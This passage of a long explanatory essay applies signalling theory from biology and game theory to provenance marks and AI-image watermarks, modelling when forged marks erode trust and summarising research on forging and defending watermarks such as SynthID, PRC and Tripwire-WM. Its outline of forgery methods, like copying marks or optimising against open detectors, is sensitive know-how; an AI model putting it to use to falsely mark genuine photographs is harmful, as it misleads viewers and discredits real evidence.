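Even in the right-hand column, honesty was far from complete. By the last rounds, more than 90 per cent of low-quality senders used the low signal, but only about 65 per cent of high-quality senders used the high one. The high signal was worth less than the full prize of 1,200 forints, because receivers awarded the prize after 80 per cent of high signals but also after 36 per cent of low ones. Sending the high signal raised the chance of winning by about 44 percentage points, which was worth roughly 530 forints. That was well above the extra 200 it cost a high-quality sender and well below the 1,500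 it cost a cheat. The gain from a signal thus depends on how far receivers act on it, for honest senders and cheats alike.

In the middle column, the extra 1,500 forints was more than the whole prize, so no sender should have used the high signal. Some high-quality senders used it anyway, and more often than low-quality senders did. Számadó and colleagues suggest that players who were often receivers themselves had a reason to keep the signals informative, or that many people prefer to tell the truth. When the two symbols cost the same, some groups developed a convention about which one meant "high quality", but the convention differed between groups and receivers did no better than chance.

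The experiment tested the two theories unequally, because the price in the rows varied by only 200 forints while the extra cost in the columns varied by up to 1,500. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a large cost to honest senders would make no difference. But according to the handicap principle, honest signals must cost something, and the students' fairly honest signals earned them money.

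### Signals that are hard to fake

Some signals, which biologists call indices, seem to need no deterrent because a cheat cannot produce them. When a spider shakes the web to warn off a rival, its weight limits how hard the web shakes, so a light spider cannot pass for a heavy one.

Chisausky and colleagues doubt that many indices are truly unfakable. A red deer's deep roar indicates a long neck, and stags with long necks are usually large and therefore good fighters. A small stag could in principle grow a long neck and roar just as deeply, but this would probably harm it in other ways. The roar would then be another signal that cheats avoid because faking it does them too much harm. Biernaskie and colleagues go further and argue that natural selection favours a bodily link between quality and signal because the link keeps weak animals from cheating when it would do them more harm than good.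 Számadó and colleagues accept that such physical limits can keep signals honest, but deny that costly signalling theory is the underlying explanation.

Chisausky and colleagues count a signal as a true index only if it directly displays the quality in question. A bird that performs an intricate dance proves that it is agile, but not that it is good at finding food, even if agile birds usually are. Similarly, a valid digital signature shows only that someone used a particular secret key, and people infer from this that a certain newsroom or camera produced the picture. A forger who steals the key, or tricks its owner into signing, can make that inference false without defeating the cryptography.

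### Wasps that punish bluffers

Other animals can also impose the cost of cheating. Female paper wasps (*Polistes dominula*) have black markings on their faces. According to *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, more aggressive wasps have broken patterns, while less aggressive ones have a single mark or none. The pigment probably takes very little energy to make, so a weak wasp could presumably produce the same markings as a strong one.

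The biologist Elizabeth Tibbetts and her colleagues altered the markings of weak wasps to make them look like strong fighters, and other wasps attacked these bluffers more. Chisausky and colleagues treat this as a case of free honest signalling, in which the threat of attack deters cheats and honest wasps lose nothing by having their markings. *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a study of fish that live in cooperative groups, likewise attributes the honesty of a visual signal to how other fish react to it.

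The wasp experiments show that bluffing has a cost, *C*. To show that this cost outweighs the gain, one would also need to know *G*, the fights and food that a bluffer wins when rivals believe the bluff.

Lachmann and colleagues explain why punishment can keep some signals honest but not others. A sparrow's badge of fighting ability takes little to produce, but a rival that doubts it can test it by coming closer or starting a fight. A peahen can't test a male's genetic quality this way, because it shows only later, in his offspring. Receivers can punish only the lies they discover, and they mostly punish those that hurt them. A car dealer who says that a car does 30 miles to the gallon when it does 20 may face a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, but probably has nothing to fear from saying that it does 10.

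Punishment can also harm honest senders. If sparrows often misread one another's badges, birds with truthful badges get into harmful fights too. In the symbols above, mistakes by the punishers raise *c* as well as *C*. A platform that suspended every account with a false mark would also punish honest users, because some false marks come from faulty software or ordinary editing tools.

### The honest user's cost and the forger's

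Making a source mark more expensive for everyone does not make it more believable. Suppose a signature costs a news agency €1 per picture and brings in €50 of extra trust and sales. A forger pays €100 to fake the signature and gains €500 from the deception. Forging costs a hundred times as much as honest signing but is still profitable. If the organisation behind the standard then charges everyone €60 per signature, the agency stops signing, because its cost of €61 exceeds the €50 it gains. The forger continues, because €160 is still less than €500. The mark would become reliable only if the forger's cost rose above €500 while the agency's stayed below €50.

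Forgers differ in how much they stand to gain. A prankster may give up if forging a mark costs €100, while a government that wants to discredit an opponent may be willing to spend more than €100,000. So a mark can be reliable on everyday pictures but fail on the few that are worth a large effort to fake, unless forging it costs more than the most valuable forgery is worth.

AI marks easily meet the first half of the condition, since they cost the generator's owner almost nothing per picture and help it comply with the law. Whether the marks stay honest therefore depends on the second half. The tablecloth trick uses a real AI edit to get a genuine photograph flagged. Its *C* is close to zero, so even a small gain makes it worthwhile.

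Social punishment is unlikely to keep easily forged marks honest online. Lachmann and colleagues expect easily made signals to fail when people meet only once, when nobody can check the claim, and when the gain from lying outweighs the likely punishment. An anonymous post of a shocking picture often meets all three conditions. A newspaper that forged a source mark would risk its reputation, but a new account has none to lose. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* describes a similar pattern in animals that exaggerate their courtship displays when they are close to death and have little future to protect.

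The source of a forger's cost also affects how long it lasts. Lachmann and colleagues point out that when the cost lies in producing a signal, natural selection favours senders that can produce it at lower cost. Senders cannot so easily reduce a cost that receivers impose. Forgers likewise have an incentive to find less costly techniques, and one who does can share the technique with others. Better software may lower a forger's risk of getting caught, but it does not reduce the fine or prison sentence.

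## What happens when cheating costs less than it gains

When a forged mark costs less than it brings in, the honesty condition fails and some people will forge, but the mark may still keep part of its meaning. Game theorists have found that a signal can settle into a partly honest equilibrium, a stable state in which some cheats use the signal and receivers believe it only some of the time. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen to a source mark, such as a news agency's signature.

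### A model of forgers and viewers

In a hypothetical feed of news pictures, a share *m* is genuine and carries the source mark. (In the earlier calculation about missing marks, *m* meant something else.) The rest are fakes. Forging the mark costs a faker *c*, including any likely fine, and the faker gains *V* if a viewer believes the picture. Here *c* and *V* replace the cheat's *C* and *G* in the honesty condition. Viewers ignore unmarked pictures, so a faker who doesn't forge the mark gains nothing.

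A viewer can see the mark but cannot tell whether it is true. Trusting a marked picture brings the viewer a gain of *B* if the picture is genuine and a loss of *D* if it is fake. Ignoring it brings neither. If a share *s* of the marked pictures are fakes, trusting one is worth, on average,

(1 − *s*)*B* − *sD*.

This is above zero as long as *s* is below

*B* / (*B* + *D*),

which is the trust threshold. For a viewer who loses four times as much from a fake as a genuine picture is worth, the threshold is one in five, or 20 per cent.

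If *c* is higher than *V*, nobody forges and viewers can believe every mark. Suppose instead that *c* is lower but viewers still believe every mark. All the fakers forge, the share of false marks passes the threshold, and viewers would do better to ignore the mark. But if viewers ignored it completely, the fakers would gain nothing by forging and would stop. Every remaining mark would then be true, so viewers would gain by trusting marks again. The equilibrium therefore lies between full trust and none.

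At equilibrium, viewers must do equally well by trusting a mark and by ignoring it, because otherwise they would all choose the better option. Let *f* be the share of fakers who forge. Genuine marked pictures then make up a share *m* of the feed, and forged ones a share (1 − *m*)*f*. The viewers' gains and losses cancel out when *mB* = (1 − *m*)*fD*, so

*f* = *mB* / ((1 − *m*)*D*).

Forging must also just break even, because otherwise the fakers would all forge or all stop. If viewers believe a marked picture with probability *q*, a forger gains *qV* on average and pays *c*. Therefore

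*q* = *c* / *V*.

The result is the same if a share *q* of viewers always trust the mark and the rest never do, so individual viewers don't have to decide at random.

This solution holds only if *c* is below *V* and *mB* is below (1 − *m*)*D*. If the second condition fails, there are too few fakes to raise the share of false marks above the threshold, so every faker forges and viewers still do best to believe every mark.

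### Three prices for a forgery

Suppose 300 of the feed's 1,000 pictures are genuine, so *m* is 0.3. Let *B* be 1 and *D* be 4, and let a forger gain €100 from a fake that convinces a viewer. The table shows the equilibrium for three forgery costs.

| Forgery cost (*c*) | Fakes with a forged mark | Share of marks that are false | Chance that a viewer believes a mark | Genuine pictures the viewer believes | Fakes the viewer believes |
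|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €120 | 0 of 700 | 0% | 100% | 300 | 0 |
| €50 | 75 of 700 | 20% | 50% | 150 | About 38 |
| €5 | 75 of 700 | 20% | 5% | 15 | About 4 |

Cutting the cost from €50 to €5 leaves the number of forgeries unchanged. What falls is belief, from 50 to 5 per cent.

Just after the price of forging drops, half the viewers still believe the mark, so a forger pays €5 for an average gain of €50. More fakers start forging, and the share of false marks rises above 20 per cent. Viewers now lose by trusting the mark, so some stop. Forging remains profitable until only 5 per cent of viewers believe the mark. Once forgers and viewers stop changing their behaviour, the number of forgeries is back to 75.

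The share of marks that are false therefore depends on the viewers' stakes. If viewers lost only 1 instead of 4 from a fake, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent and 43 per cent of fakers would forge, but if forgery cost €50, viewers would still believe half of the marks. How often viewers believe marks depends on the forgers' stakes. If a believable fake were worth €1,000 to its maker instead of €100, viewers would believe only one mark in twenty, while the share of false marks would stay at 20 per cent. Fewer viewers would thus believe a signature on a picture that could bring down a minister than the same signature on a picture of a football match.

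Cheaper forgery mainly harms genuine pictures. Viewers believe 150 of them when forgery costs €50 but only 15 when it costs €5. An auditor who counted only false marks or successful deceptions would miss this harm, because the last two rows of the table have the same number of false marks and fewer fakes fool viewers when forging is cheaper.

In both rows, viewers also stop benefiting from the mark on average, because forgers increase in number until the losses from trusting it equal the gains. The mark still carries information, since 80 per cent of marked pictures are genuine, compared with 30 per cent of the whole feed.

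### When honest users give up

So far, every genuine picture has carried the mark automatically. In practice, a newsroom can decide whether to sign. Suppose it pays *h* for each picture it signs and gains *W* when a viewer believes the mark. Signing is worthwhile as long as (*c*/*V*)*W* is greater than *h*, or

*c* / *V* > *h* / *W*.

If signing a picture costs a newsroom €5 and a believed picture is worth €50, signing covers its cost only if viewers believe at least 10 per cent of marks. They do when forgery costs €50, but when it costs €5 they believe only 5 per cent, and the newsroom loses money by signing. It stops signing, and so do others like it. In the resulting signal collapse, only forged marks are left, viewers ignore them, and the forgers have no reason to continue either.

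A smaller group of honest users could not keep the marks believable. They would need viewers to believe at least a tenth of marks, which would make a forgery worth at least €10 to a faker who pays €5. All 700 fakers would then forge, so at least 70 per cent of marks would be false and no viewer would trust them.

The condition is equivalent to *W*/*h* > *V*/*c*, so honest users must get more for each euro they spend than forgers do. Chisausky and colleagues warn against treating such ratios as a general test of honesty. They show that when signals vary in strength, honest senders can get less for what they spend than cheats would and still signal honestly. The ratio test works here because the mark is either present or absent.

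Making honest marks cheaper can keep them in use, but it doesn't make viewers believe them more often. The news agency in the previous section paid €1 for a signature worth €50. It would keep signing until belief fell below 2 per cent, so it would still sign even if forgery cost €5. If cameras signed every picture at no cost to the owner, honest marks would never disappear, but belief would stay at *c*/*V*, however low that was.

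Collapse may be hard to reverse. Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* models workers who buy education to prove their ability to employers. If employers ignore education, workers don't buy it, and employers then have no reason to start paying attention to it. In the model, this state is stable no matter how much education costs. Similarly, if forging a source mark became expensive again after a collapse, no newsroom would gain by being the first to sign pictures for viewers who had stopped looking at signatures.

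Signals can also collapse because honest senders never had much reason to use them. Scott, Kiers and West (2025), in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, modelled plants that could warn their neighbours of an insect attack. A false warning could benefit the sender by making its neighbours waste resources on defence, but natural selection did not favour true warnings because they helped these competitors. False warnings spread only until the neighbours evolved to ignore all warnings.

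### Warnings that pay even when most are false

A viewer who heeds an AI mark dismisses the picture, which protects the viewer if the picture is synthetic but is a mistake if it is a genuine photograph. In the threshold formula, *B* becomes the loss avoided by heeding a true warning, and *D* the loss from heeding a false one. If missing a true warning does nine times as much harm as heeding a false one, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. Viewers do better to heed the mark until there are more than nine false warnings for each true one.

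This helps explain the drongos' success. Flower counted about three false alarms for each true one, although Scott and colleagues cite these birds as a case where deception can persist because it is infrequent. By the formula, babblers should keep fleeing at that rate if ignoring a true alarm harms them more than three times as much as fleeing from a false one, which seems likely.

The threshold for an AI mark depends on what the viewer is deciding. Someone who sees a video of a relative asking for money could lose their savings by ignoring a true warning, but heeding a false one might only mean making a phone call. For an editor with a picture of a minister taking a bribe, dismissing real evidence may be worse than publishing a fake. If it is four times as bad, the editor's threshold is only 20 per cent. The same mark could be worth heeding in the first case and not in the second.

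A high threshold keeps the warning useful to viewers, but it also helps forgers. Suppose people are arguing over 1,000 pictures. AI made 300 of them, which all carry true AI marks. The other 700 are genuine, and each embarrasses somebody who would gain €100 if viewers dismissed it. If the threshold is 90 per cent and forging a mark costs €50, all 700 people put a false AI mark on the picture that embarrasses them. That makes 70 per cent of the marks false, which is below the threshold, so viewers still do best to dismiss every picture, including the 700 genuine ones. There is no partly honest equilibrium, because *mB* is greater than (1 − *m*)*D*. Cheaper forgery reduced belief in the source mark, but here it would leave belief unchanged and only increase the forgers' profit.

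False marks may still be rare overall. If 1,000 of a million AI-marked pictures were falsely marked, a company could correctly report that 99.9 per cent of its marks are accurate. But most of the million would be cartoons, advertisements and holiday jokes, which nobody would gain by discrediting. If 1,000 of the marked pictures were in public dispute, and 950 of those were falsely marked, then 95 per cent of the marks on disputed pictures would be false, which is above even the 90 per cent threshold. Viewers who relied on the company's figure would keep trusting marks on disputed pictures when they should ignore them.

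False marks would gather on disputed pictures because people forge a mark only when doing so is worth it to them. Viewers are also most likely to act on a mark when the picture is disputed, whereas they don't need one to decide what to do about a cartoon. The useful figure is therefore the share of marks that are false on the kind of picture the viewer is deciding about. Wheeler's capuchins seem to have made a similar distinction near contested bananas.

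### How likely is a partly honest equilibrium?

Biologists have studied partly honest signals for decades. A 1993 mathematical model showed that the handicap principle could not rule out all dishonesty. The model implied that signals need to be honest only on average if senders use several strategies at equilibrium.

Twenty years later, Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger described an equilibrium much like the one above, called a hybrid equilibrium. Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013) explains it using chicks that beg for food. Hungry chicks always beg, and some less hungry chicks do too. The parents never feed a silent chick and feed a begging one only some of the time. In most bird species, begging takes little effort and doesn't attract predators, so the parents' response was hard to explain with the handicap principle. The hybrid equilibrium can exist even when signals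 are easy and safe to send.

An equilibrium matters only if populations can reach it, so Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, tested this with computer simulations of a parent and a child. The child is either needy or healthy, and can send a costly signal to request a resource such as food. The parent sees only the signal. Because the two are related, the child also loses a little when the parent gives something up. An honest equilibrium exists if the signal costs more than a healthy child would gain overall from the food but less than a needy child would. If the signal costs less than the healthy child's gain, a hybrid equilibrium can exist instead, in which the parent responds to the signal with a probability equal to its cost divided by the healthy child's gain, which is again *c*/*V*.

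Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random games in which the signal cost enough for an honest equilibrium. They started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies and let the populations evolve for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, very few starting mixtures led to honest signalling. They then generated 1,000 games with cheaper signals and ran these for 50,000 generations, because evolution is much slower near the hybrid equilibrium. Populations in these games were significantly more likely to reach the hybrid equilibrium than populations in the first set were to reach the honest one.

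Those results came from two different sets of games, so Kane and Zollman also ran another 1,000 games in which the children could choose between an expensive signal and a cheap one. In the vast majority of these games, populations were more likely to end up using the cheap signal partly honestly than using the expensive one honestly.

The hybrid equilibrium became implausible only when the signal cost almost nothing. As the cost approaches zero, parents at this equilibrium respond so rarely that it is hard to distinguish from the state in which they never give, and the simulated populations seldom settled there. If anyone can forge a mark for a few cents, viewers would in theory still believe a small fraction of such marks, but the simulations suggest that people might not reach that state.

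The simulations don't show how common partly honest signals are in nature. Kane and Zollman drew the costs and benefits at random, and they compared the hybrid equilibrium with the handicap principle but not with other explanations of honesty, such as punishment. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, notes that earlier simulations of animals threatening each other gave conflicting results, with some finding a rich mixture of honest and dishonest strategies and others finding no such mixture. Provenance marks have an advantage over a random starting mixture, because their first users are mostly honest and viewers begin with some reason to trust them.

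Evidence from real animals is scarce and hard to interpret. Hugh Drummond, a biologist who studies seabirds called blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore a chick that is begging intensely for up to 20 minutes and then feed it. This might be the partial trust that the theory predicts, or the parents might be waiting until the food is digested enough to bring up. Kane and Zollman add that a hybrid equilibrium can look like an honest one with random errors, unless researchers use the right statistical tests.

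The best candidate so far is a hummingbird, the white-necked jacobin. Some females have the bright colours of males, and according to the University of Washington, these females suffer less aggression and get more nectar. If all females looked like males, other birds would stop being fooled. Zollman and colleagues (2025) argue that the species has therefore settled into a mixture in which some females "lie" and other birds sometimes believe them. Their model can account for the mixture of colours, but they built it from existing behavioural data (Johndrow, *Cloaked in Color*, 2025), so new observations would be a stronger test.

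People can also communicate partially. *Communication without common interest* (2020), a laboratory experiment, tested the prediction directly, using signals that cost too little to remove the conflict between sender and receiver. It reports that some information still got through.

### Rises and falls in trust

The formulas describe a balance, but senders and receivers may keep overshooting it. Suppose forgery costs €50 in the example and 80 per cent of viewers trust the mark. Forging then brings in €80 on average, so more fakers start doing it. When more than 20 per cent of marks are false, viewers lose by trusting them and gradually stop. Once fewer than half of viewers believe the mark, forgers lose money and begin to quit. The remaining marks become more reliable, trust recovers, and forging becomes profitable again.

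Whether these swings die out depends on how people adjust. In one version of Wagner's job market, workers and employers copied others who were doing better. When education was too cheap to deter less able workers, the population could circle the hybrid equilibrium endlessly. In another version, a few people at a time switched to whatever was best under current conditions, and the population could settle at the equilibrium. Viewers who pick up habits from one another might behave more like the first version, but nobody has tested this for provenance marks.

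Kane and Zollman's model also produces endless cycles, and random events can make the swings larger. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024) simulated individual animals with the chance variation that occurs in real evolution. The populations tended towards the hybrid equilibrium but often swung drastically around it. The researchers suggest that biologists could look for such swings as evidence of hybrid equilibria in nature.

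Another kind of cycle involves new signals. Shiojiri, Ozawa and colleagues (2010), in *Herbivore-Specific, Density-Dependent Induction of Plant Volatiles*, studied cabbages that release odours when caterpillars eat them, attracting tiny wasps that lay their eggs in the caterpillars. The researchers put 3, 15 or 30 diamondback moth caterpillars on seedlings for a day, removed them, and let inexperienced wasps choose between two plants. One cabbage variety released about the same large amount of odour however many caterpillars had fed on it, and the wasps could not tell badly infested plants from lightly infested ones. Kale, which belongs to the same species, released more odour when more caterpillars had fed on it, and the wasps generally preferred the more heavily damaged plants.

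Shiojiri and colleagues interpret the constant odour as "crying wolf", because a plant with few caterpillars gains protection while the wasp wastes its time. They acknowledge that the odour may instead have evolved as an early call for help that could prevent a larger attack, since diamondback moths tend to lay eggs on plants that already have caterpillars. They also did not test whether experienced wasps learn to tell the difference. But they cite evolutionary models in which dishonest signals spread, honest senders benefit from switching to a new signal, and cheats then copy that one too.

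If provenance marks followed this pattern, companies would replace each discredited watermark or signature with a new one, and trust would recover until forgers caught up. Researchers could not tell from one survey showing low trust in a mark whether the signal had collapsed or was at a low point in a cycle. They would need to measure both trust and forgery repeatedly.

### What the model leaves out

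In the model, viewers know how many marks are false. Real viewers have to judge from their own experience and the forgeries that come to light, so they may not stop trusting a mark at the threshold, even though that would serve them best. They could keep trusting a mark long after it has passed the threshold, or abandon a reliable one after a single scandal.

The model also leaves out reputation, because it treats every encounter as the first. Chisausky and colleagues mention that receivers might punish a cheater by ignoring its future signals, which would raise *c* for established senders.

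Most genuine photographs carry no source mark, but in the model they all do. If only 30 of the 300 genuine pictures had the mark, there would be seven or eight forgeries at equilibrium instead of 75, and 20 per cent of marks would still be false. The number of forgeries should therefore grow as more honest users adopt a mark, even if the mark becomes no less reliable.

Instead of trusting or ignoring a mark, viewers can check the picture independently, for instance by contacting the photographer. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and lowers the viewer's payoff by 0.4, on the scale where accepting a genuine picture adds 1 and accepting a fake subtracts 4. Viewers then do equally well by checking and by trusting when 10 per cent of marks are false, because trusting also loses them 0.4 on average. At the new equilibrium, the share of false marks is half what it was. Viewers accept every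 genuine picture, either on trust or after a check, so honest users no longer have a reason to give up.

This improvement depends on many people checking. Forging breaks even only if a share *c*/*V* of viewers trust the mark without checking it, so with forgery at €5, the other 95 per cent would have to check. That many viewers seem unlikely to check an ordinary picture, though several newsrooms might check an important one. Running a watermark detector would not be enough, because it confirms only that the mark is present.

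The model assigns one fixed cost to each forgery, but a mark that is expensive to forge the first time may be cheap to forge afterwards. The first forger may have to spend €10,000 working out a method. If others then use it on 10,000 pictures, the average cost is €1 per picture, plus the work on each one.

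## Forging a watermark and designing against it

A forger can copy a watermark from one picture to another, or keep altering a picture until a detector finds a mark the watermark's owner never put there. Designers can make both harder, but usually give up some durability, speed or public access. The watermarks in wide use depend heavily on keeping their workings secret. Stronger protections have so far appeared only in research papers.

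### How an image watermark works

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the two neural networks that make up Google's SynthID for images. An encoder adds a pattern to a finished picture by changing its pixels very slightly. A decoder scores how strongly any picture seems to carry that pattern. Because the encoder needs only the finished picture, it works with any company's image generator.

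Google trained the two networks together. Let *x* be a picture, *f*(*x*) the same picture after the encoder has marked it, *g* the decoder, and *t* a random everyday change such as cropping or compression. Training looks for the *f* and *g* that make the average of

error(*g*(*t*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + error(*g*(*t*(*x*)), unmarked)

as small as possible, while the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) stays below a set limit. The left-hand term grows when the decoder misses the mark in an altered picture, and the right-hand term grows when it finds a mark that isn't there.

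A stronger pattern survives more changes and can hold a longer message, but people may notice it. The developers tested this by looking at marked and unmarked versions side by side and guessing which was which. They wanted the mark to be faint enough that they would guess right only about half the time. They also picked 30 everyday changes that the mark should survive, including rotations, photo filters and added text. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell that still carried the mark after people had taken screenshots of it and shared them on several platforms.

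The pattern can also carry a message, or payload. SynthID-O, a version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which is more than enough to identify the company or tool that made it. The owner decides whether a picture is marked by setting a threshold for the decoder's score. Google's published comparison with other watermarks used thresholds that one unmarked picture in a thousand would pass. At that rate, a million checks of unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a thousand, so a public detector needs a stricter threshold. Errors that involve no forgery still seem to happen. Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images whose posters denied using AI.

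### Watermarks in text

Google also uses the name SynthID for a text watermark, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining SynthID*. The mark has to lie in the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, usually choosing from several that would fit. A typical text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to favour some of these candidates slightly. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can check for the mark by counting how often the favoured words appear.

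Suppose the key favours half of all candidate words. An unmarked text of 200 words would then contain about 100 favoured words, and the chance of it containing at least 130 is less than one in 50,000. In an unmarked text of 20 words, the chance of the same proportion, at least 13 favoured words, is about 13 per cent. Short texts are therefore hard to mark reliably. So are texts that leave the model no real choice of words, such as a famous poem recited from memory.

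The mark survives copying and reformatting because it is in the words themselves. Paraphrasing or translating the text weakens the mark. A small edit hardly affects the count, so adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the meaning of a marked text and leave the mark in place. The company whose model wrote the original would then appear to have produced the opposite statement.

### Why durable marks are easier to forge

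*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a watermark's robustness, its ability to survive changes, from its security, which includes resistance to forgery. The two can conflict. A decoder that recognised only the original file would fail after one screenshot, so developers train it to find the mark in a much larger set of pictures. The larger that set is, the easier it becomes, in principle, to make the decoder find the mark in an unrelated picture by changing that picture in a way nobody notices.

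In 2025, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed how to forge watermarks that the generator builds into a picture from the start, which designers had considered especially durable. According to the university's *Semantic Watermarks for AI Image Recognition Can Be Easily Manipulated*, a forger needed only one marked AI picture to transfer its mark to a real photograph or a new AI picture, without the secret key or the owner's generator. The photograph in the university's example came out with slight blurring and shifted edges.

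An open detector can help a forger too. A yes-or-no answer shows whether an attempt has worked, and a numerical score shows whether it has come closer. A forger with a copy of the detector can calculate which changes raise the score. In *PP-Mark*, Ko and Kim (2026) gave simulated forgers full access to the detectors of six existing watermarks. All six detectors accepted every forgery, although the forgers could change each pixel only very slightly. The thresholds were lenient enough that one unmarked picture in a hundred would have passed, but a stricter threshold probably wouldn't stop a forger who can calculate how to raise the score.

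### The cost of the first forgery and of later ones

Some research watermarks are already easy to forge. In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested two recent designs, PRC and GS++. The table shows their results for these designs without extra protection, along with results from Bochum and from Ko and Kim.

| What a forger needs | Copying a mark from another picture | Fooling a detector directly |
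|---|---|---|
| Samples | One marked picture | Only the picture that is to carry the false mark |
| Access | None to the owner's system | The complete detector |
| Computing | Enough to run an image generator | Enough to run the detector repeatedly |
| Success rate | 98–100% on real photographs; 69–97% on new AI pictures | 100% for six watermarks |

Copying a watermark worked better on real photographs than on new AI pictures, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a photograph as evidence. The lower success rates for new AI pictures occurred when forgers used an older generator than the owner's.

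These figures don't give the cost of forging SynthID. PRC and GS++ hide their marks in the random noise from which a generator starts, whereas SynthID's encoder alters finished pictures. Wang and colleagues also cite a successful forgery of a mark added to finished pictures, but the cost of forging one watermark may not apply to another. Weatherbed's *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* reported in April 2026 that a software developer claimed to be able to strip SynthID from AI images or insert it into other works, which Google denied.

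Whichever watermark is the target, the average cost of a forgery depends on how long the forger's tool keeps working. Let *F* be the cost of developing the tool, *N* the number of forgeries it produces before it stops working, and *v* the work on each one. Leaving penalties aside, the average forgery cost is

*c* = *F*/*N* + *v*.

With *F* at €10,000, as before, and *v* at €1, the average cost per forgery is €2 if the tool lasts for 10,000 forgeries but €201 if the owner notices and disables it after 50. A forger who gains €100 from each believable fake would profit in the first case and lose money in the second.

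Someone who downloads a finished tool pays only *v*, however much its developer spent. The developer may have built it out of curiosity or for recognition, without expecting to earn back *F*. A high development cost therefore delays forgery but may not prevent it for long. To deter people who already have the tool, the owner has to raise *v*, make the tool stop working or increase the likely penalty.

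Forgers can also choose the easiest method. Adding a strip of AI-generated tablecloth to the photograph of the minister still produces a genuine watermark with very little effort, and better protection against copied patterns would not prevent this. A payload could help by recording whether AI had made the whole picture or edited part of it. The detector would then have to display the difference clearly enough for viewers to notice.

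### Tying the mark to the picture

If every picture carried the same pattern, a forger could isolate it and add it to other pictures. SynthID's encoder therefore makes a pattern that depends on the picture. Gowal and colleagues added a penalty during training to reduce the chance that a pattern taken from one picture would work on another. Google uses this protection on its images, but Gowal and colleagues did not prove that it holds. They write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks "as difficult and expensive as possible".

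The protection also assumes that attackers have limited information and computing power. Its drawbacks are hard to separate from those of SynthID's other features, although Gowal and colleagues say that preventing marks from being transferred between pictures may worsen image quality. Their experiments compared SynthID-O's picture quality and durability with those of other watermarks, but the results don't show how often a forger could transfer its mark.

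Google also explored keeping a compact description, or fingerprint, of every picture it generates. A detector could then require both a valid watermark and a match in the database. A real photograph of the minister with a forged mark would fail because Google never generated it. This assumes the database is complete and the photograph doesn't closely resemble anything in it. Accidental matches become more common as the database grows, and storage is expensive, so Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited time, after which the detector could no longer confirm genuine AI pictures this way. They present fingerprints as a natural complement to watermarks but don't say that Google's public detector uses them.

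Researchers have tried to tie the mark to what the picture shows. SEAL, one of the designs in Cao and colleagues' survey, calculates its hidden pattern partly from a description of the image, so a mark copied from a picture of a beach to one of a restaurant should fail. Another design, SemBind, does something similar and keeps the mark undetectable to anyone without the key. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, SemBind still accepted 9 to 55 per cent of real photographs with copied marks when the forger used the owner's generator. It also made the mark less durable. In the worst case, it accepted 60 per cent of genuine marked pictures after blurring, compared with 84 per cent for the same watermark without SemBind.

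### Reporting forgeries to the owner

When SemBind rejects a forgery, the detector returns the same result as for an ordinary unmarked picture, so the owner doesn't find out that someone has tried to forge the mark. Wang and colleagues designed Tripwire-WM, a system that also raises an alert.

It works with generators that start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the generator used in most of the experiments, the noise consists of 16,384 numbers. PRC and GS++ hide their marks in the plus and minus signs of these numbers. Copying a mark also copies the sizes of the numbers, and Tripwire-WM stores a summary of the original picture in those sizes.

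The generator first makes a draft. A secret neural network reduces the draft to 128 bits that describe roughly what it shows. The system adds error correction, scrambles the result with secret random bits and writes it into the sizes of the starting numbers. The generator then makes the final picture from this adjusted noise. To write a bit, the system either leaves a size *a* alone or replaces it with

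Flip(*a*) = *F*⁻¹(1 − *F*(*a*)),

where *F*(*a*) is now the share of random sizes smaller than *a*. A size of 1.64, which is larger than 90 per cent of them, becomes 0.13, which is larger than only 10 per cent. Since *F*(*a*) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so is 1 − *F*(*a*), and the adjusted noise has the same distribution as ordinary noise.

A detector with the key estimates the starting noise from the finished picture and reads the hidden summary. It also makes a new summary of the picture and compares the two. If someone copied the mark from an AI picture of a sunset to the photograph of the minister, the hidden summary would describe a sunset, so the detector would reject the picture and alert the owner. If heavy processing has made the hidden summary unreadable, the detector normally rejects the picture without an alert.

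The table gives results for forgers who used the owner's own generator. The original pictures came from captions of everyday photographs.

| Watermark and defence | Real photographs with a copied mark: accepted | Reported as forged | New AI pictures with a copied mark: accepted | Reported as forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRC alone | 99.0% | – | 95.6% | – |
| PRC with SemBind | 17.0% | – | 16.9% | – |
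| PRC with Tripwire-WM | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.4% | 94.3% |
| GS++ alone | 100.0% | – | 96.9% | – |
| GS++ with SemBind | 55.0% | – | 46.2% | – |
| GS++ with Tripwire-WM | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.8% | 93.9% |

Each figure for real photographs comes from only 100 forgeries. But Wang and colleagues repeated the test with other prompts and another forger's generator, and Tripwire-WM accepted none of the forged photographs, 800 in total. With a larger generator, SDXL, it accepted at most 2.4 per cent of either kind of forgery.

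It did worse on new AI pictures when their prompts differed more from those used to train the summary network, accepting 10 to 13 per cent of the forgeries. Most of the forgeries it accepted resembled the picture that supplied the mark. The summary can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so it could miss a forgery that replaced one politician with another in the same scene.

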